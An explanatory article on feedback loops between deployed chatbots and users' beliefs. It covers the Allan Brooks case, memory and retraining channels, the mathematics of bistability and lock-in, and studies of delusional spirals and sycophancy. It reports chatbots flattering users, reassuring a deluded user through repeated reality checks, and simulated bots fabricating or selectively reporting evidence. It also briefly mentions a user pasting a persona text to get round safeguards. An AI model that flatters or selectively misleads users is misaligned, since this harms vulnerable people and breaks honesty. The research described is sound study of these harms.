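# Feedback Loops Between Deployed AI Systems and User Beliefs: Stable Regimes, Lock-in and Undetected Drift

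## What is the feedback loop between an AI system and its users' beliefs?

In a feedback loop between an AI system and its users' beliefs, the system's behaviour changes what people believe, and those beliefs change how the system later behaves. The loop is very short in chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text to produce more of it, because any opinion a user voices becomes part of the input to the next reply. Researchers ask whether the loop can settle into more than one lasting state and whether anyone can reverse a move between states. They also ask whether the operator, the organisation that deploys the system and holds its records of use, would notice such a move. Most of the mathematical work dates from 2025 and 2026, and few of these researchers have fitted their models to data from people.

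In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about the number pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts that Brooks remarked that mathematics looked like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and the reply called this "incredibly insightful". As he offered bolder ideas, the praise grew stronger. Within 36 messages of his question about pi, ChatGPT's output described him as piercing "the veil", and within days he believed that he had founded a new mathematics that could break the world's encryption. He had doubts throughout. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report from 2025, he spent 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. ChatGPT's replies reassured him each time. He stopped believing this when he presented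 the theory as a hypothetical in a new chat with Gemini, Google's chatbot, and the answer put its chance of being true close to zero.

Brooks's messages could also affect ChatGPT's responses beyond the exchange in which he typed them. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to the company's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company also trains its models on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, though neither account of the case says whether Brooks's conversation was used for training. A single case also can't establish how much of his belief ChatGPT caused. His friends encouraged him, and a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times saw signs of a manic episode, although his own therapist did not think he was psychotic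 or delusional.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the system

Brooks formed a belief about the world, that his formulas worked, and a belief about ChatGPT, that he could trust its judgment of formulas. He already trusted ChatGPT before he developed his theory. For years he had asked it for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and once whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. He told the Times that its answers had always seemed right to him.

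A user's trust in the system should be treated separately from their other beliefs because it determines how much each later reply changes those beliefs. Praise from a chatbot has much more effect on a user who considers it an expert than on one who considers it a flatterer. Trust also affects what a user accepts as a correction. When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, he already assumed it was reliable, so fifty such checks told him little more than one. By the time his brother warned him about mania, Brooks trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother.

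Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, make a similar distinction in their account of chatbots and mental illness. They expect a chatbot's validation to strengthen both a user's harmful beliefs, such as paranoia, and the user's picture of the chatbot as a companion with a mind. Direct evidence on how that picture affects users' beliefs is limited. They cite one study, on a general-knowledge task, in which seeing chatbots as intelligent predicted shifts in belief better than seeing them as conscious did.

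### Four channels from users back to the system

An AI system influences its users through the replies they read. Users influence the system through four channels, which work at very different speeds.

Conversation context acts within minutes, because a language model computes each reply from the text of the exchange so far, including any conviction the user has stated. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a higher or lower level of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side drove paranoia on the other, but no human took part, so the result concerns only the model's half of the loop. The Times gave excerpts of Brooks's conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Gemini affirmed the theory when given this history, although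 it had dismissed the theory without it. Framing also mattered, since Milton reports that Gemini's reply to an earlier, more leading question from Brooks had mentioned near-unprecedented genius. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds signs of two-way amplification in the real chats of 19 people.

Stored memory carries a belief from one conversation into the next, over days and eventually years. OpenAI introduced it in April 2024 as a list of facts that users mostly asked ChatGPT to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, a background process designed for "multi-year time horizons" that turns many past chats into a continually updated summary of the user. Such a summary can feed sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a profile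 of the user directly before a question and measured how often models endorsed a claim they should have challenged. Across 14 models, the profile raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. The personas were synthetic and each test ended after one reply, so the figure describes only one step of the feedback loop. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also generally links memory profiles to more agreement, but found no such increase in Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

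Feedback through ratings and retraining usually takes weeks or months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days and concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had by then released five major updates of that model in about a year, but updates can be far more frequent. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports producing a new version from user interactions every five hours, although what it learns from them concerns code.

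How strongly ratings favour agreement depends on who gives them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred with rejected answers in three collections of human judgements. In the collection with the strongest effect, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margins in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. On false claims about morals and personal relations, voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values slightly disfavoured it. People did not always favour agreement in these data, but a small margin can still matter if training repeats it many times.

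Users' choice among products is the slowest channel, operating over months to years, and the least documented. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people may spend more time with chatbots that validate them, and companies have reason to build products that people keep using. Milton writes that in 2025, when OpenAI was about to introduce a less flattering model, members of one Reddit group held virtual funerals for the chatbot partners they expected to lose. Brooks's choices worked both for and against the loop, since he bought a ChatGPT subscription in the first week but escaped by consulting a competing chatbot.

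Context and memory change the system for one person, whereas retraining changes it for everyone who uses the model. Memory can also feed into retraining. OpenAI states that it may use saved memories, like chats, to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on.

### The loop as a rule for the next belief

The mathematics needs only one variable to begin with. Let *x* be a user's confidence in some claim, and let one round of the loop consist of a message, a reply and the user's reaction. A rule *f* then gives the next confidence from the present one:

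xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ)

A fixed point is a value that the rule leaves alone, so that f(x) = x. It is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance, and a stable regime is the same thing for the system and its users taken together. Stability depends on the loop gain, the size of a small change in belief after one trip round the loop relative to its size at the start. On a graph of *f* the gain is the slope at the fixed point. Below 1, disturbances fade; above 1, they grow. (A negative slope makes the belief overshoot from side to side, and then only the size of the slope counts.)

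Suppose a user's confidence in a belief rests at 4 on a ten-point scale, and a flattering reply lifts it to 5. If the loop has a gain of 0.5, the excess over 4 halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and is below a thousandth after ten rounds. If the gain is 1.2, the excess grows to 1.2, then 1.44, and passes 6 after ten rounds, which takes her confidence off the scale.

In both cases the rule is a straight line, so it crosses the line where the next belief equals the present one at most once, unless the two coincide. A linear loop therefore has at most one isolated equilibrium, and beliefs either return to it or keep moving away from it. Two separate stable regimes require a curve that is shallow near each regime, so that disturbances fade, and steep somewhere between them. Confidence may well behave like this, since a person who is nearly certain can't become much more certain, while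 an undecided person can change their mind a lot after one reply.

The curve f(x) = x²(3 − 2x) is a simple illustration, not fitted to data, with confidence now running from 0 to 1. Its fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the gain is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. A user who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, toward disbelief, while one who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, toward certainty. They end with opposite convictions even though they use the same assistant under the same rule. The basin of attraction of a regime is the set of starting points from which the loop ends there. Here the basin of disbelief is everything below 0.5, and the basin of certainty is everything above. Bistability is the existence of two stable regimes under the same conditions, so that history decides which one holds. A light switch is bistable because it rests either up or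 down, depending on how it was last moved.

Now make the assistant more agreeable, so that in every round it also closes a fixed share *a* of the user's remaining distance to certainty:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + a(1 − f(xₜ))

At a = 0.1 the sceptic's resting place has risen from 0 to 0.17, and the edge of its basin has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33. At a = 1/9 the two meet at 0.25, and beyond that value of a the sceptical regime no longer exists and everybody ends up certain. A tipping point is a value like this one, at which a stable regime disappears or loses its stability. Mathematicians call the event a bifurcation. For example, when someone leans out of a canoe, the boat rights itself up to a certain angle and then rolls over.

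Suppose the operator sets *a* to 0.2, and over five rounds a complete sceptic's belief rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.28, 0.36, 0.43 and then 0.52. If the operator then removes the push, the belief keeps rising to 1 under the original rule instead of returning to 0, because it has already crossed 0.5. This is an example of hysteresis, where a system does not return to its old state after the condition that moved it goes back to its old value.

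Drift is a gradual, systematic change in users' beliefs or the system's behaviour that nobody chose. The sceptic's move from 0 to 0.17 is drift without a change of regime. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often fail to notice drift. Capture is the state in which one side of the loop mostly determines the other and the forces that used to correct it have weakened. An example is a village newspaper that depends on one advertiser and has stopped printing complaints about him. Lock-in is the persistence of a dominant belief or value despite contrary evidence or changed conditions, as with staff who still think their Friday report is vital years after head office stopped reading it. The formal model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term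 only for irreversible entrenchment.

### The precedent of recommender systems

Before 2025, most theory of this kind concerned recommender systems, the software that picks videos, products or news items for each user and learns from what they click. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) treats a user's interest in an item as a quantity that changes each time the item appears. In the paper's linear model, each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k and adds a constant. The magnitude of interest grows without limit when the absolute value of 1 + k exceeds 1, which is the loop-gain condition again. The paper also separates two effects that people often confuse. It uses "echo chamber" for the change in a person's interest through repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for the system's narrow selection of what to show.

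In simulations from 2019, a system that knew the user's interests perfectly drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn from clicks, and one that chose items at random was slowest. Even random choice did not prevent the extremes, because the simulated user's own reactions caused them. The 2019 paper proposed continually adding new items so that no item is shown an unlimited number of times. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems (2021)* extended such work to users whose interests shift at random and noted that, in many cases, nobody had yet fully described when the loop exists.

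Studies of real users gave more mixed results. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of film ratings in which the range of recommended items narrowed over time, several studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers, and work on Facebook in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues listed randomised trials that found echo-chamber effects, along with opposing findings, and reported that systematic reviews had reached no definite conclusion. A model in which users' interests drift without limit therefore shows only that this can happen, and each of its assumptions about how people react needs testing.

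A recommender tunes its ranking to each user, while a language model, as Qiu and colleagues point out, mostly learns from all its users together and returns the result to all of them. The concern with chatbots is therefore one bubble shared by all users rather than many separate ones. In Qiu and colleagues' model of this feedback loop, a whole population settles on a false belief when mutual trust exceeds a threshold. Memory and personal profiles bring back individual bubbles, but users still share the same language model.

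Conversation also differs from a ranked list because a chatbot can write a reply to an objection, while a news feed can only make the objection harder to find. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that a chatbot influences how people frame a question and weigh the evidence, as well as what they see, and that confidence can rise over repeated exchanges even when no new information has come in. They offer this as a framework for research and present no measurements of their own. Brooks's transcript contains an example. When he told the chatbot that his brother suspected he had delusions of grandeur, it sent a long message that included a section on why he had none and an offer to help him write a humbler version of the story for his brother.

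## Do chatbots and users measurably change each other's beliefs?

Most experiments measure only half of the feedback loop. Researchers show people a chatbot's answer and record how their opinions change, or they give a chatbot a user's history and record how its answers change. To study both halves, they need long records of real conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues analysed such records from 19 people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. They call their results the first quantitative evidence that a person and a chatbot can amplify false beliefs through mutual influence.

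### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants through a public survey, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Moore and colleagues count 391,562 messages in the remaining logs, while Mehta and colleagues count 390,447. Ten of the 19 people mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight.

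There were too many messages to read by hand, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check each one for 28 kinds of behaviour. It flagged delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. In the chatbots' messages, it flagged 21.2 per cent for misrepresenting themselves as sentient and more than 80 per cent for signs of sycophancy. These totals don't establish who influenced whom, because a chatbot that flatters users in four out of five messages does so before ordinary remarks as well as delusional ones.

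Mehta and colleagues therefore looked at the order of events. They used one label, "delusional", for messages that sincerely endorsed an impossible or extremely implausible idea, and did not mean it as a psychiatric diagnosis. A model applied the label. A majority of three human raters agreed with the model on 67 per cent of the user messages it marked as delusional, and the model found 80 per cent of those the majority had marked. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75 and 82 per cent. The raters also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 for user messages and 0.60 for chatbot messages.

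### Four paths of influence

A delusional message from the chatbot may make the user's next messages more delusional, and a delusional message from the user may do the same to the chatbot's. Each side can also influence itself. People tend to hold on to a belief once they have put it into words, and language models tend to continue in line with what they have already written. The statistical model treats each of these four paths in the same way:

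zₜ = r(zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here uₜ is the number of new delusional messages on the path since the last turn, r is the share of influence that remains after each turn, and zₜ is the influence still active. The model multiplies zₜ by the strength of the path and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

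If chatbots merely echo their users, the model should predict users' messages about as well without the path from chatbot to user. Mehta and colleagues also fitted this one-way version, which omits three parameters: the path's average strength, the variation in strength between people, and the rate of decay. The two-way version fitted far better. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, was 2988.49 with three degrees of freedom. By chance alone, a value above 16.3 would occur about once in a thousand tests.

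However, this statistic grows with the number of messages, so its size does not measure the strength of the influence. The link is very unlikely to be due to sampling error, but it adds little to the prediction of a typical message. If about half of the messages came from users, the extra path raised the probability that the model assigned to each actual user message by less than 1 per cent on average.

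The user's estimated influence on the chatbot starts stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user, but fades faster. It starts at 5.68 log-odds and has a half-life of 0.46 turns, compared with 1.25 log-odds and 0.81 turns for the chatbot's influence on the user. A turn is one message by the side being influenced. The model applies one turn of decay before the first reply, so neither influence acts at its full starting strength. A single delusional message from the user adds 1.26 log-odds to the chatbot's first reply, 0.28 to its second and 0.06 to its third. One from the chatbot adds 0.53, 0.23 and 0.10 to the user's next three messages. The chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two after about 2.3 turns.

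Suppose the chatbot and the user would each otherwise endorse a delusion in 10 per cent of their messages. After one delusional message from the user, the chance that the chatbot's first reply endorses a delusion rises to 28 per cent. After one from the chatbot, the chance for the user's next message rises to 16 per cent. The chatbot's influence lasts longer, but by the third message both chances are back to about 11 per cent, so the effect persists only if delusional messages are repeated.

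Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much influence was active, on average, at each message in the logs.

| Path | Average influence (log-odds) | 95% interval | Share of messages with influence above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to itself | 1.09 | 0.77 to 1.40 | 25.8% |
| User to self | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.63 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.8% |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 3.2% |

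The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest because it persisted, so each new delusional message added to the remaining effect of earlier ones. With one delusional message per turn, the chatbot's influence on the user can build up to only 0.92 log-odds. With the same starting strength but a half-life of five turns, it could reach 8.4. In the logs, the chatbot's self-influence at one message still correlated with its level 17 chatbot messages later, while the correlation for the user's influence on the chatbot lasted only 4.

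Part of the reason is that language models are trained to produce text that is probable given the text so far, and a sudden contradiction is improbable. Once a conversation contains an endorsement of a theory, later replies therefore tend to endorse it too, as Gemini's did when the Times gave it excerpts of Brooks's chat. In these logs, the chatbots' consistency with their own earlier messages had more influence than their agreement with the user, although public discussion mostly blames sycophancy for such cases. Some of that consistency may reflect the topic, since a conversation about a delusional theory usually stays on it for a while.

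### Would the delusions have developed anyway?

The opposing view is that a user's delusions would have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot replied. People with psychosis have long worked new technology into their delusions. Some believed that radio or television presenters were talking about them, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to their beds. These cases don't show that the technology caused the illness. Psychiatrists have also long known that contradicting a delusion is a poor way to treat it, so a more sceptical chatbot might not have helped.

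The one-way model puts this view into statistical form, and its poor fit is evidence against the view. But the comparison shows only that a chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next messages, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this Granger causality, and a hidden cause can produce it. For example, a manic episode might make a man more convinced of his theory every day while the chatbot merely mirrors him. If the labelling model misses some of his delusional messages but flags the chatbot's replies to them, those replies contain information about his state that his own labels lack. They then help to predict what he writes next even though they had no effect on him. The statistical model also gives each person one fixed baseline for the whole log, so an episode that builds up over weeks may look like influence between messages.

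The labelling could also have created some of the pattern. The labelling model processed each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores labelling errors, and that showing that earlier messages predict later ones is necessary for a causal claim but does not prove it. An experiment that tried to produce such delusions would be unethical.

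The sample also limits the conclusions, because everyone in it had experienced delusions and had chosen to share their chat logs with researchers who study chatbot harms. It includes nobody who told a chatbot a strange idea and soon dropped it, so the results can't show how often chatbots strengthen such beliefs or why some people resist.

### Experiments on how systems change users

Researchers can ethically run experiments on milder beliefs. These give much better evidence of cause because researchers choose what the AI system shows each person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) began with a small error in perception. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad"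 53 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad. A new set of participants chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before seeing any of the network's answers. They then made 300 more judgements, and saw the network's answer after each one. Their own first judgements were "more sad" 50.7 per cent of the time in the first block with the network and 61.4 per cent in the last, so they had learned its bias and applied it to faces before seeing its answer for them.

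People did not amplify the bias in the same way. When the researchers replaced the network with human participants who had studied the first group's answers, these participants chose "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, a rate not significantly different from the first group's. People who then saw these participants' answers did not become more biased over time. When participants saw the network's answers but thought a person had given them, their bias grew less than when they knew the answers came from an AI system.

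The network was trained on human answers with a bias of about 3 percentage points, and new users ended up with an average bias of about 6 points, or 11 points by the last block, which would be a loop gain of 2 to 4 in this report's terms. However, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the new users' answers, so the experiment covers one trip round the loop, with different people at the start and the end. The gain also depended on the quality of the human answers. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with that bias, the network answered "more sad" every time. When people's answers are noisy, a network can learn little from them except their bias, and it can improve its predictions by exploiting that bias.

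The face experiment used a simple image classifier, but chatbots influence people through written arguments. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale before and after reading an AI-generated response. In the opinion task, the response supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half, so changes of mind unrelated to the response should roughly cancel out. Ratings moved an average of 10.9 points toward the AI's position. They moved 15.4 points on factual claims, where the AI's answers were always correct.

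Detailed responses were more persuasive than brief ones. A neutral tone moved people by 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for a highly confident tone and 10.6 for a hesitant one. Confident responses changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but they did not make people switch sides significantly more often than hesitant ones did. An operator that counted only people who switched sides would have missed part of the effect of confident responses.

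In 28.7 per cent of all trials, people already agreed with the AI and became more certain after reading its response, which is the most relevant result for an agreeable chatbot. In another 21 per cent, they switched to the AI's side. In 19.3 per cent, they moved away from the AI's position, although some of them had misread it. People who began with strong beliefs also moved less than those who began with weak ones. A loop with two stable regimes needs this smaller movement near certainty, among other features, but Wu and colleagues tested only one response per claim, so their results can't show what repeated exchanges would do.

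Two studies come closer to ordinary chatbot use. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as confirming evidence would, raising their confidence without bringing their answers closer to the truth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise personal decisions. The outcomes concern relations with other people rather than beliefs about facts, so the study doesn't show whether false beliefs would build up over the same period. It does show that researchers can run randomised trials of flattering chatbots for weeks, at least on everyday subjects.

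### Experiments on how users change systems

Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each student had one continuous conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini, with an average of 90 queries per student. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. The forum's members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it suggested no fault.

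Even without any history, the models gave such replies in 30 to 73 per cent of cases. In three of the models, a short memory profile distilled from the student's conversation raised the rate more than the full conversation did: by 45 percentage points against 12 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 against 2 in Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 against 4 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout behaved differently, with a rise of 25 points for the full conversation. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either, so memory does not necessarily increase agreement.

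These increases do not all come from the user. When the researchers filled the context with artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student, agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain told MIT News that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). In those cases the model's behaviour changes during use, but not because of the user's beliefs.

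In a second test in the same study, two of the models wrote short explanations of political topics, with and without a student's history, and the student rated how closely each matched his or her views. History alone made no significant difference. When the model could infer the student's politics correctly, the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is evidence that users' views can change what a model writes even when users don't state them in the request. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether the closer match changed the students' opinions.

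Such a match could strengthen the loop if users trust a system more when it agrees with them. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites an experiment in which flattering replies increased users' trust in the system and their preference for it.

Longer contexts can also change a model's positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for up to ten rounds, and then repeated the questions. By "belief" they mean only what a model answers or which action it chooses. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade it with factual information, GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7 per cent. These rates are high partly because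 the researchers picked safety questions on which the two models initially disagreed.

Models also changed position when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2 per cent of political questions and GPT-5 to 13.5 per cent. Searching the web for material had a smaller effect, of 1.7 to 10.8 per cent across six models. In the persuasion tests, models' stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, but their choice of actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A user who checked only a model's stated positions could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

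The persuaders in this study were other language models, so the percentages don't measure the effect of ordinary users. In the chat logs, a user's influence on the chatbot faded within a few turns. The two results could both hold if a user's argument first changes the chatbot's reply, and the chatbot then maintains the change by staying consistent with that reply. Geng and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything in the context, including the model's own earlier concessions, whereas the analysis of the logs separates the user's influence from the chatbot's.

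### Why influence in both directions is not enough for two stable regimes

If chatbots and users influence each other's beliefs, they form a feedback loop, but that loop may have only one stable regime. Two friends who influence each other's taste in music, for example, can end up with the same shared taste wherever they start. For two stable regimes to exist, the loop's gain must also exceed 1 somewhere between them.

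In the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Each simulated user began by complaining that colleagues had not invited them to lunch, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message. The coefficient from the user's paranoia to the paranoia in the chatbot's next message was 0.450, and the coefficient in the other direction was 0.374. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia, so they built part of the amplification into the design.

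Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.17, so a rise in the user's paranoia returns to the user at about a sixth of its original size. The rise can still grow if the user and the chatbot each retain enough of their own earlier paranoia. If both retain the same share *s*, the rise grows only when s + √(0.450 × 0.374), or about s + 0.41, exceeds 1. Because these equations are linear, paranoia would either return to its usual level or climb until it reached the end of the scale.

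The model of the 19 chat logs is nonlinear because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so it could have two stable states. A rough calculation with the average estimates suggests that the user and chatbot influence each other too weakly to produce them. If one side endorsed a delusion in every message, the accumulated influence would reach 0.92 log-odds on the user and 1.62 on the chatbot. A probability is most sensitive at one half, where it changes a quarter as fast as the log-odds, so the gain around the loop is at most (0.92 ÷ 4) × (1.62 ÷ 4), or about 0.09.

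Self-influence could change this result, and so could people whose coefficients are far above the average. A self-influence path acting alone needs more than 4 log-odds of accumulated influence before its gain can exceed 1. The chatbot's influence on itself is the most likely to reach that level, since it was above 2 in a quarter of its messages. Mehta and colleagues did not test for two regimes. Their model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so if the chatbot's self-influence did create a second regime in the model, that regime would end with the conversation.

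Real users can carry the effects of one conversation into the next. One participant described by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the text into many new conversations and kept revising it. Stored memory has a similar effect without any effort from the user. A test for two stable regimes would have to include these links and follow people who start with different levels of belief under the same conditions, to see whether their levels of belief still differ at the end. The 19 logs can't be used for this comparison because they all come from people who became deluded. With a formal model of a single user, such as the one in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), researchers can simulate the same person many times.

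## Can an agreeable chatbot leave the same user in either of two stable beliefs?

Two groups of researchers have simulated a single user talking to a flattering chatbot, and in both models the same user can end up believing either the truth or a falsehood. In one model, her confidence keeps growing for as long as the conversation lasts. In the other, it settles at one of two levels if the flattery is stronger than her own tendency to return to doubt. Neither group estimated its model's parameters from data on people.

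### A rational user and a flattering bot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. Vaccines are safe in the simulated world, but she starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that they are. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by how much more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

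In each round, the user first states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time. The bot then privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each favours safety with probability 3/5, which would be 2/5 if vaccines were dangerous. The bot then sends her one report. With probability π, it flatters her by choosing the report that best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make that report up. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. Finally, she updates her belief on the assumption that the bot is always honest and impartial.

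Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood at any point. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot, significantly more common at π = 0.1, and increasingly common as π rose, reaching half of conversations at π = 1. They cite measurements that put π for real chatbots at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. A bot that made up reports at random, whatever the user had said, also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every π above 0. False reports therefore caused some spirals even without feedback, and feedback caused more.

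The main figures can be checked by hand. A report in favour of safety multiplies the user's odds on safety by 1.5, and a report against it divides them by 1.5. In log-odds, each report is therefore a step of the same size, about 0.41, up or down. Reaching 99 per cent confidence from 50 takes 12 net steps. With an impartial bot, 60 per cent of steps lead toward the truth, and the chance of ever falling 12 steps the other way is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. The same method gives about 31 per cent at π = 0.5 if the conversation has no time limit. (Both figures are this reference's own calculations.)

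At π = 1 the bot's reports contain no information about vaccines, so half the users end up with each belief. Chandra and colleagues say the outcome depends on the opinion the user first expressed. By this reference's calculation, a user ends up believing that opinion only about 74 per cent of the time, because after one round she is still only 60 per cent sure of it and may well express the opposite opinion in the next.

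### Why true statements can still mislead

Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that could report only real evidence but could choose which piece to mention. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. Each piece of evidence has a 40 per cent chance of supporting her, so the chance that at least one of the two pieces does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. A flattering bot will report that piece, so she hears evidence of danger in 64 per cent of such rounds. Every report is true, but she wrongly assumes that the bot picked it at random. This bot caused fewer spirals than one that made things up, but still significantly more than an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1.

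Selected examples can mislead real people too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then showed them more sequences over three rounds. When it picked sequences that fitted both the true rule and the participant's guess, 8.4 per cent found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points out of 100. When it showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A GPT-5.1 chatbot with no instructions about how to choose sequences did no better than the confirming one, at 5.9 per cent. Sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess did not help significantly more than confirming ones, so the benefit of the random sequences may not have come from contradiction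 alone.

Batista and Griffiths also proved that when a chatbot draws its examples from what a rational user's current guess predicts, each user becomes more certain of some hypothesis. The probability given to each hypothesis, averaged over many such users, does not change. The experiment was too short to show whether people's confidence would level off.

### What happens when the user suspects flattery

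In another version of the simulation, Chandra and colleagues accurately told the user how the bot flatters, but not how often. She started by treating every value of π as equally likely, then used the bot's reports to infer both π and whether vaccines are safe. Spirals became much rarer, but a bot that made things up still caused significantly more of them than an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell once π reached 0.6, because the reports then matched her opinions so regularly that she detected the flattery and discounted them, and her belief stayed close to 50 per cent.

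The bot that reported only real evidence misled this suspicious user more often than the one that made things up. Its effect was significant at every π from 0.2 upward, probably because selective reporting of true evidence is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows how the prosecutor selects evidence.

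They also argue that real people can resist flattery no better than an ideal reasoner can. This is too strong, since a person who ignores the chatbot altogether will never spiral. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and that it is unknown how often real users spiral. The word "prove" in its headline overstates the result, because the rates come from simulations with settings that Chandra and colleagues describe as arbitrary but plausible.

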